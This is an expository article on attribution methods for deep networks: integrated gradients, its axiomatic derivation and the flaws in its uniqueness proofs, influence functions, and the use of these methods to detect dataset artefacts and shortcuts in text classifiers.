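# Attribution methods for deep networks: integrated gradients, training-example influence and the search for artefacts in text classifiers

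## Feature scores, training-example scores and artefacts

Attribution methods explain individual predictions of a trained neural network by giving numerical scores to the things each prediction depends on. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, by their contribution to the output. Instance attribution, also called training data attribution, scores the training examples by their influence on that output. Researchers use both to check whether a model has learned the intended task or some accidental regularity in its data.

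A well-known regularity of this sort occurs in IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where some reviewers write a rating such as "8/10" into the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built an automatic editor that looks for a small change to a text that reverses a classifier's prediction. In one review full of praise, the editor changed only "7/10" to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative, although the classifier labelled 95.9% of IMDB test reviews correctly.

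### From tokens to a prediction

A text classifier first splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. An encoder network mixes these vectors so that each depends on the tokens around it, then condenses them into a single vector that represents the whole text. A final linear layer turns this representation into one score per class.

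In symbols, let a text $x$ have tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$, and let $h$ be its representation. The class scores are $s = Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last layer. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$F_c(x) = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}.$$

Many studies relevant to attribution for text use this design, including *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which uses the language model BERT as the encoder. A more recent example is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which averages the token vectors of a smaller BERT into 768 numbers and trains only the linear layer on top, so any difference between two trained classifiers must come from that layer.

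Training fits the parameters $\theta$ (all the adjustable weights) to $n$ labelled examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log F_y(x)$, which depends only on the predicted probability of the correct label $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples.

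That average does not distinguish correct answers reached for good reasons from those reached for bad ones. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a crude rule gives the right output on most training examples, minimising the loss does little to make a model learn anything subtler.

### What a gradient measures

For each number in an input, the gradient of the output gives the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. With text, these numbers are the entries of the embeddings, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "8" to "4".

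Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, explain why such slopes might show which words matter. The score $S_c$ of class $c$ is a complicated function of the embeddings $e$, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}.$$

The slopes $w$ then act like the coefficients of a linear model. On the sentence "I hate the movie", all three networks that Li and colleagues trained had steep slopes at "hate" and shallower ones elsewhere.

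The size of a token's gradient shows how sensitive the model is to that token, but not whether the token supports the prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) therefore scores each token $t$ by $-\nabla_{e(t)} L_{\hat y} \cdot e(t)$, the negative dot product of its gradient and its embedding $e(t)$. Here $L_{\hat y}$ is the loss computed as if the model's own prediction $\hat y$ were the right answer. A positive score marks a token that supports the prediction, and a negative score marks counter-evidence. Colouring the tokens by score produces a heat-map, or saliency map.

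But gradients can mislead. When Li and colleagues gave their simplest network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients were large only in the second clause. The network must have been using the first clause, because it classified the whole sentence as very negative but the second clause on its own as positive.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example of how a gradient score can miss an input that matters. Let $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit for a change that $x$ alone produced. A film classifier's output could level off in the same way on a review with five sentences of praise and a "10/10". Integrated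 gradients, the method the paper proposes, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline (a reference input that represents the absence of information) to the actual input.

### Two questions about one prediction

Suppose the classifier labels the review "great movie, 6/10" as positive, and we want to know which parts of the review mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues define an answer as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input feature $i$ to the output relative to the baseline. The trained model stays fixed.

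One can also ask where the model came from. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, turn this into a counterfactual: what would the model do with the same review if a particular training example $z$ had been missing? Write $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that training would have reached without $z$. The influence of $z$ on a test example is then the change in loss,

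$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

If the difference is positive, the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ was supporting the label of the test example. Training examples with negative scores oppose that label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a typical opposing example as one that the model represents similarly to the test example but that has a different label. Retraining once per training example is far too slow for a large network, so influence functions estimate the result from gradients and curvature.

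Methods for scoring features and methods for scoring training examples share many techniques. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts both kinds of method into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. A perturbation method can delete a token and run the model again, or delete a training example and train the model again. Gradients can approximate the result of either experiment with less computation, but because the approximation is local, it can be inaccurate for large changes.

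A heat-map may show that "6/10" mattered, but Han and colleagues object that it cannot show why, since it does not refer to the training data. It can also highlight only tokens that appear in the review being classified. Instance attribution finds influential training examples, and might return a review containing "like it. Rating 8/10". But it returns the whole review, so a person has to work out whether the rating, the praise or something else made it influential, which is mostly guesswork when the review is several hundred words long. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore propose training-feature attribution, which scores the tokens inside the influential training examples.

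Feature scores and training-example scores are not always consistent with each other, though they were when Han and colleagues tested them on sentiment analysis. The researchers deleted one token at a time from test texts and checked how many of the most influential training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed the same. When they deleted the token with the highest saliency score, 65% stayed, compared with 84% for a token with a middling score. This is the expected pattern, because removing the main support for a prediction should change its explanation most.

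They repeated the test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). On this task, deleting the token that counted most *against* the prediction caused the largest disturbance, and only 33% stayed. The samples were small (50 texts for sentiment and 30 for inference), but the result makes sense if single words carry much of a review's sentiment, while inference depends on relations between words that no per-token score captures well.

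### Artefacts in the data, shortcuts in the model

Whether it is a mistake for a sentiment classifier to use the rating depends on the task, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues define artefacts relative to the task. Let $f(x)$ equal 1 if a text has some feature and 0 otherwise; for instance, $f(x) = 1$ if the review contains a rating of 7 or more. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that produced the training data, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ the ideal distribution for the task one wants the model to learn. The feature $f$ is an artefact if $f(x)$ correlates with the label $y$ in $\mathcal{D}$ but not in $\mathcal{D}^*$.

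Nobody can sample from $\mathcal{D}^*$, so people can disagree about what counts as an artefact. A reviewer who writes "8/10" usually liked the film, and a company that only needs to sort reviews might want its classifier to use the rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count the rating as an artefact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, which presumably does not state the label outright.

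Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go much further in *Competency Problems*, holding that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" in a positive review therefore counts as an artefact. They grant that the word is useful for accurate classification, but object that a model can exploit it without understanding how sentences express sentiment, since "amazing" also appears under negation and in sarcasm. On the looser definition, "amazing" is a legitimate clue as long as it still goes with praise in $\mathcal{D}^*$. Researchers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether they had found a fault, even if they agreed on every attribution score.

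Grunenwald and colleagues also distinguish artefacts by origin: features that the label itself generates, features that share a hidden cause with the label, and correlations that arise from how the examples were selected. The rating looks most like the first kind, since the reviewer's verdict produces it.

An artefact is a property of data, and a shortcut is a model's use of an artefact to make predictions. A model does not necessarily use the artefacts in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large inference dataset whose labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this alone does not show that a model trained on MNLI relies on "never". *UNMASK* tests for reliance by having a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect feature while keeping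 the meaning, then measuring whether the probability of the associated label falls. Of ten features that correlated with labels, BERT relied on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the features associated with contradiction, though both models had trained on the same data.

In sentiment analysis, Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure found no shortcuts at all. That hardly clears film classifiers of using ratings, because the procedure tests only patterns that a language model has proposed and that pass several statistical filters. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the ratings directly, on 100 reviews that all contained one:

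| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The classifier therefore relies partly on the rating as a shortcut. Removing the rating almost never changed the prediction, because the words of the review were enough to support it, but a contradictory rating changed the prediction in about a third of cases.

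Ordinary test scores would not have revealed this, because a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training set contains the same artefacts, and a model that relies on them can still score well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner. The network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved.

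Artefacts also differ in how easily token scores can display them. A granular artefact is a discrete unit such as the token "8", while an abstract artefact is a pattern across the text. McCoy and colleagues studied word overlap in inference, where a model might predict that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI contains 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on sentence pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%. No single word in such a pair causes the error, so it is unclear what a heat-map should highlight.

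### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. For the classifier that Ross and colleagues edited, a heat-map that highlights "7/10" in a positive review would be less plausible than one that highlights "wonderful", but more faithful.

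An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing about how the model reasons.

An odd-looking attribution could therefore be the fault of the network or of the attribution method, and the attribution alone isn't enough to tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. They took this as a bad correlation that the network had learned, but it might equally have been an error of the attribution method.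 Deleting the word and watching the output adds a third possible explanation, because the output may change only because the shortened text is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate these explanations, so they turned to axioms.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering. Even this is hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

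The evidence comes from theorems about what attribution scores can imply and from experiments in which researchers randomise a model's weights, remove input tokens, plant a shortcut in a known location, or retrain without the supposedly influential examples. Case studies on real datasets and experiments with people test whether the scores lead anyone to an actual fault.

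## Deriving integrated gradients from axioms

A common test of an attribution method changes the features it scores highest, for instance by randomising the brightness of an image's top-scoring pixels, and measures how far the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this test, which has the same weakness as deleting words from a text. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. But the surroundings can also be useful evidence. For example, the leaf under a cabbage butterfly may help to identify the butterfly. The researchers therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that provably satisfies them.

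### The axioms

Let $F$ be the function that a network computes, for instance its probability for the label "positive". Let $x$ be the input and $x'$ the baseline, each a list of $n$ numbers. Six axioms constrain the scores:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score. |
| Sensitivity(b), or dummy | If $F$ does not depend on a feature, its score is zero. |
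| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same scores. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, the two features have equal scores. |

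Sundararajan and colleagues regard Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance as fundamental. Implementation invariance matters because two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to change when no prediction does. Completeness is most useful when people act on the number itself, such as an insurance premium that a model computes from credit data. Linearity applies to models that average the outputs of several others.

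### Where earlier methods fail

Plain gradients violate Sensitivity(a), as the flat stretch of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ showed. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, fails in the same way.

Guided backpropagation sends a signal from the output back to the inputs, much as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but discards the signal at a ReLU whenever it is negative. Consider the small network

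$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output steadily from 2 to 0. But the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so guided backpropagation always gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Deconvolutional networks, an older method with a similar rule, have the same fault. In a text classifier, a fault like this could hide a word that counts against the predicted class.

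Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), avoid flat regions by comparing the input with a baseline. Instead of a slope, they use the ratio of two finite changes: how much a unit's output changed between baseline and input, divided by how much its input changed. This solves the problem with Sensitivity(a) but breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate it with a second network,

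$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. When $x_1 \geq 1$, the quantities inside the outer ReLU are equal, and when $x_1 < 1$, both outputs are zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(3, 1)$.

In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from $-1$ to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT multiplies each contribution by one half. This gives $x_1$ a score of $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$. In $g$, the input to the outer ReLU and the output both go from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The inner term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ contributes 2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ contributes $-1$, so the scores are 2 and $-1$. LRP also scores the two networks differently.

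Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by noting that ratios of finite changes do not generally obey the chain rule, which guarantees that a gradient is the same whichever intermediate quantities are used to compute it. In a single chain of one-variable functions, the ratios would cancel, so this would not matter. But where two inputs meet at one unit, the ratio depends on their joint change, and therefore on how the network groups its intermediate steps.

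### Adding up gradients along a line

Gradients do not depend on the implementation, and comparison with a baseline gets past flat regions. Integrated gradients combines the two by walking in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, so the score is the change in the feature times that average slope. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is one half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the change in the output. Integrated gradients gives the networks $f$ and $g$ the same scores, 1.5 and $-0.5$.

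The proof of completeness takes a few lines. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the way. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the scores.

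The other axioms also follow from the formula. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only gradients of $F$, and linearity because differentiation and integration are both linear. A feature that $F$ ignores has zero slope everywhere, so its score is zero. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness and one further step, which Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) supply in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. When only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives every other feature a score of zero, so that feature must receive the whole difference in $F$. For attribution methods in general, completeness does not imply Sensitivity(a).

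The completeness proof also needs some care because a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradient would be 0 instead of 1. A path can also run entirely through points where the function is not differentiable. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives at any point on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

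Their corrected theorem requires $F$ to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep it can be, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks satisfy the first condition, and the second fails only in special cases like the crease.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

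Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with $F(x) - F(x')$ and using more steps if the two differ. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the sum should be 1. If the software sets the slope at the corner to zero, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 steps give 0.993. The check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out, and it cannot detect a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

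Completeness also lets users add up scores by group. The researchers studied a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. For one molecule, they found that pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed $-3\%$.

### Sharing an interaction

Suppose a toy sentiment classifier has two features, $x_1$ for a word of praise and $x_2$ for a high rating. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output is

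$$F(x_1, x_2) = 0.2x_1 + 0.6x_1x_2.$$

Praise alone raises the output by 0.2, a rating alone does nothing, and the two together raise it by 0.8. For a review with both, and a baseline of $(0,0)$, the straight line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slopes there are $0.2 + 0.6\alpha$ for praise and $0.6\alpha$ for the rating, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.6\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 0.6\alpha\, d\alpha = 0.3.$$

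The scores add up to 0.8, as completeness requires. Gradient-times-input gives 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4, because it counts the interaction once for each feature.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that when a function depends on a single feature, any attribution satisfying completeness and dummy must give that feature the whole change in output. With linearity, the same holds for each part of a sum of one-feature functions. The 0.2 from the first term therefore belongs to praise, and it remains only to decide how to divide the 0.6 that praise and rating produce together.

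The answer depends on the path from baseline to input. A path method follows some curve $\gamma(t)$ from $x'$ to $x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt.$$

Integrated gradients is the path method for the straight line. The toy classifier shows how much the choice can matter:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Praise | Rating |
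|---|---|---|
| Add praise, then the rating | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Add the rating, then praise | 0.8 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All three paths satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

One could also average over paths. The Shapley–Shubik method, from game theory, switches features one at a time from their baseline to their input values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages the changes over all possible orders. For the toy classifier, it averages the first two rows of the table, which gives 0.5 and 0.3, the same as integrated gradients.

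The two methods give different attributions for other functions, such as Sundararajan and colleagues' example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The first feature is always the smaller on the straight line $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Shapley–Shubik credits whichever feature moves second, because the minimum stays at zero until both have moved. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

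The same function also shows a weakness of integrated gradients. At $(1, 1.01)$ all the credit goes to $x_1$, while at $(1.01, 1)$ it all goes to $x_2$. Shapley–Shubik gives each input half the credit in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that for networks with ReLU or max units, integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, so a tiny change in the input may change the scores a great deal. This cannot happen if the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous.

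In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an example that favours integrated gradients. They consider the function $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline, where the output is a product of 101 twos, 100 of them from $x_1$. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik divides it equally between the two variables, a split they call naive.

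Shapley–Shubik requires a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to try every order, and even one order needs 10,000 calls to the network. The method also evaluates hybrids of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the scores. Integrated gradients raises a similar concern with text, since a point halfway between the baseline and a word's embedding does not generally correspond to any word.

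### The uniqueness claim and its counterexamples

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a principled reason for choosing the straight line. They drew on the economics of cost sharing, where several parties use a common facility and the problem is to decide how much each should pay towards $F(x)$, the cost of meeting their demands $x_1, \dots, x_n$. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley had proposed a rule for dividing this cost, and its formula is the same as that of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero demand.

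Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps. They first cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, can also satisfy all six axioms, so they claimed uniqueness only among methods that use a single path.

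Both steps turned out to be faulty. Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, where the total cost never falls when someone demands more and no one's share is negative. He proved that, under these conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which each feature moves in one direction only. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and its attributions must be allowed to be negative.

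Lundstrom and colleagues show that this difference invalidates the first step. For example, with $F = x_1x_2$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,0)$, a path can go up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as $x_1$ increases, and returns to 0 on the third as $x_2$ decreases. So $x_1$ receives a score of 1 and $x_2$ receives $-1$, even though $x_2$ has the same value in the input and the baseline.

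This method satisfies all four axioms of the first step, but no average of monotone paths could produce it, because on such paths no input to an increasing function like $x_1x_2$ gets a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same mistaken use of cost-sharing theorems in two later papers that claimed uniqueness for path methods or integrated gradients.

Paths that double back can produce very strange attributions. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each feature one half. Each clockwise lap of the unit square before the straight line adds 1 to the score of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from that of $x_2$. After ten laps the scores are 10.5 and $-9.5$, which still add to 1. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths that may double back.

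Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. They illustrate the role of symmetry with the function $x_1x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The score of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it, so a path that bows to one side can give the two features unequal scores. For any monotone path between these points that leaves the diagonal, some symmetric function gives the two features unequal scores. But symmetry preservation applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so it does not constrain the path when either pair of values differs.

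One can therefore use the straight line where symmetry preservation applies and a curve everywhere else. In a version by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, feature $i$ moves according to

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

If both features change by the same amount between baseline and input, they change at the same rate and the path is straight. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 0.5)$, the path curves. For $F = x_1x_2$, it then gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each feature, although both methods preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines, but it shows that the axioms do not uniquely determine the straight path.

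### Repairing the claim

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature have a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This rules out the detour that gave $x_2$ a score of $-1$ and the laps around the square. The methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, at least for functions with continuous derivatives.

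The proof adds a linear function to the network to make it non-decreasing, like a cost function. A steep enough linear function always exists because a function with continuous derivatives has a maximum steepness on a bounded region. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and by linearity, subtracting the linear function's scores leaves the network's. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that almost all the paths avoid running along creases, where the network is not differentiable.

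The set of averages still includes Shapley–Shubik, so selecting the straight line requires further conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the straight line is the only single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when the units of measurement change, for example when someone converts a temperature input and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. The path between any two points must therefore be a stretched copy of one path from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(1, \dots, 1)$, and symmetry forces that path to be the diagonal.

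Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise integrated gradients without assuming a single path. One such result uses proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Investors in a common fund might share the return in the same way, in proportion to what they put in. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1,3)$, the output of 64 must divide into 16 and 48, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. They admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

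Symmetric monotonicity is perhaps easier to defend for a model. If feature $i$ never has a steeper slope in $F$ than feature $j$ has in $G$, anywhere between baseline and input, then $i$'s score per unit of change in $F$ must not be higher than $j$'s in $G$. Features that do not differ from the baseline must score zero.

This determines how to share an interaction. The slope of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, and so is the slope of $x_2^3/3$ with respect to $x_2$. At $(1,1)$, with a zero baseline, the score of $x_1$ in the first function must therefore equal the score of $x_2$ in the second. The second function depends only on $x_2$, which must receive its whole output of $\tfrac13$. So $x_1$ must receive $\tfrac13$ of $x_1x_2^2$, which leaves $\tfrac23$ for $x_2$. Shapley–Shubik would give each feature one half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use repeated comparisons of this kind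 to show that every product of powers must be divided among its features in proportion to their exponents, as it is under integrated gradients. They then extend the result to other smooth functions by approximating the functions' slopes with polynomials.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between the hidden layers of a network, bases another proposal on directions instead of units. Such layers have no natural set of axes, so one can rotate the axes until the vector in question lies along one of them, and that axis should then receive all the credit. A path that leaves the straight line would give credit to other axes for some functions. The same reasoning might apply to word embeddings, whose individual entries seldom mean anything alone. But the proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem for the general form of the attribution, so it also seems to need non-decreasing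 positivity or something similar.

Some path methods do not use a straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes all path-based generalisations as satisfying the original axioms except possibly symmetry. This holds when the path does not depend on the model. *IG2* (2024) constructs its path from the model's own gradients and claims completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but not linearity. Linearity is hard to keep with such paths because two models and their sum may each have a different path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which includes causal relations among the features in the calculation, gives up one axiom and needs extra conditions for some of the others.

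### What an axiomatic proof establishes

The theorems take the function, input and baseline as given, so they cannot show that the baseline is sensible. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ but $(0,1)$ with the baseline $(1,0)$. Both attributions satisfy the axioms because they explain different comparisons. The first compares the output with its value when both features are absent, and the second with its value when only $x_2$ is absent. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros that corresponds to no word, so it can be hard even to say what comparison the attribution explains.

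The scores also do not predict the effect of removing a feature. In the toy sentiment classifier, deleting the rating lowers the output by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, but the rating's integrated gradient is 0.3. Deleting the praise lowers the output by 0.8, but its integrated gradient is 0.5. Gradient-times-input, which violates completeness, predicts both effects exactly here. When features interact, the separate effects of deleting them need not add up to the total change, so a method that always satisfies completeness cannot always match those effects.

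People disagree about whether completeness is worth this drawback. One commenter on the post by Apollo Research rejected the axiom and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. Someone replied in its defence that scores without some limit of this kind hardly count as attributions. Completeness seems indispensable for dividing up an insurance premium, but it is less useful for finding out whether a classifier would change its prediction if the "8/10" were removed.

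Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the axioms are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, its scores for a smooth model equal gradient-times-input, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. With features between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most $LdM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ measures how sharply the model curves, and $L$ measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. All methods that satisfy these three axioms therefore give nearly the same scores when the model is nearly linear. They worry that known faults of gradient-times-input, such as a tendency to pick out edges in images, could carry over to the other methods.

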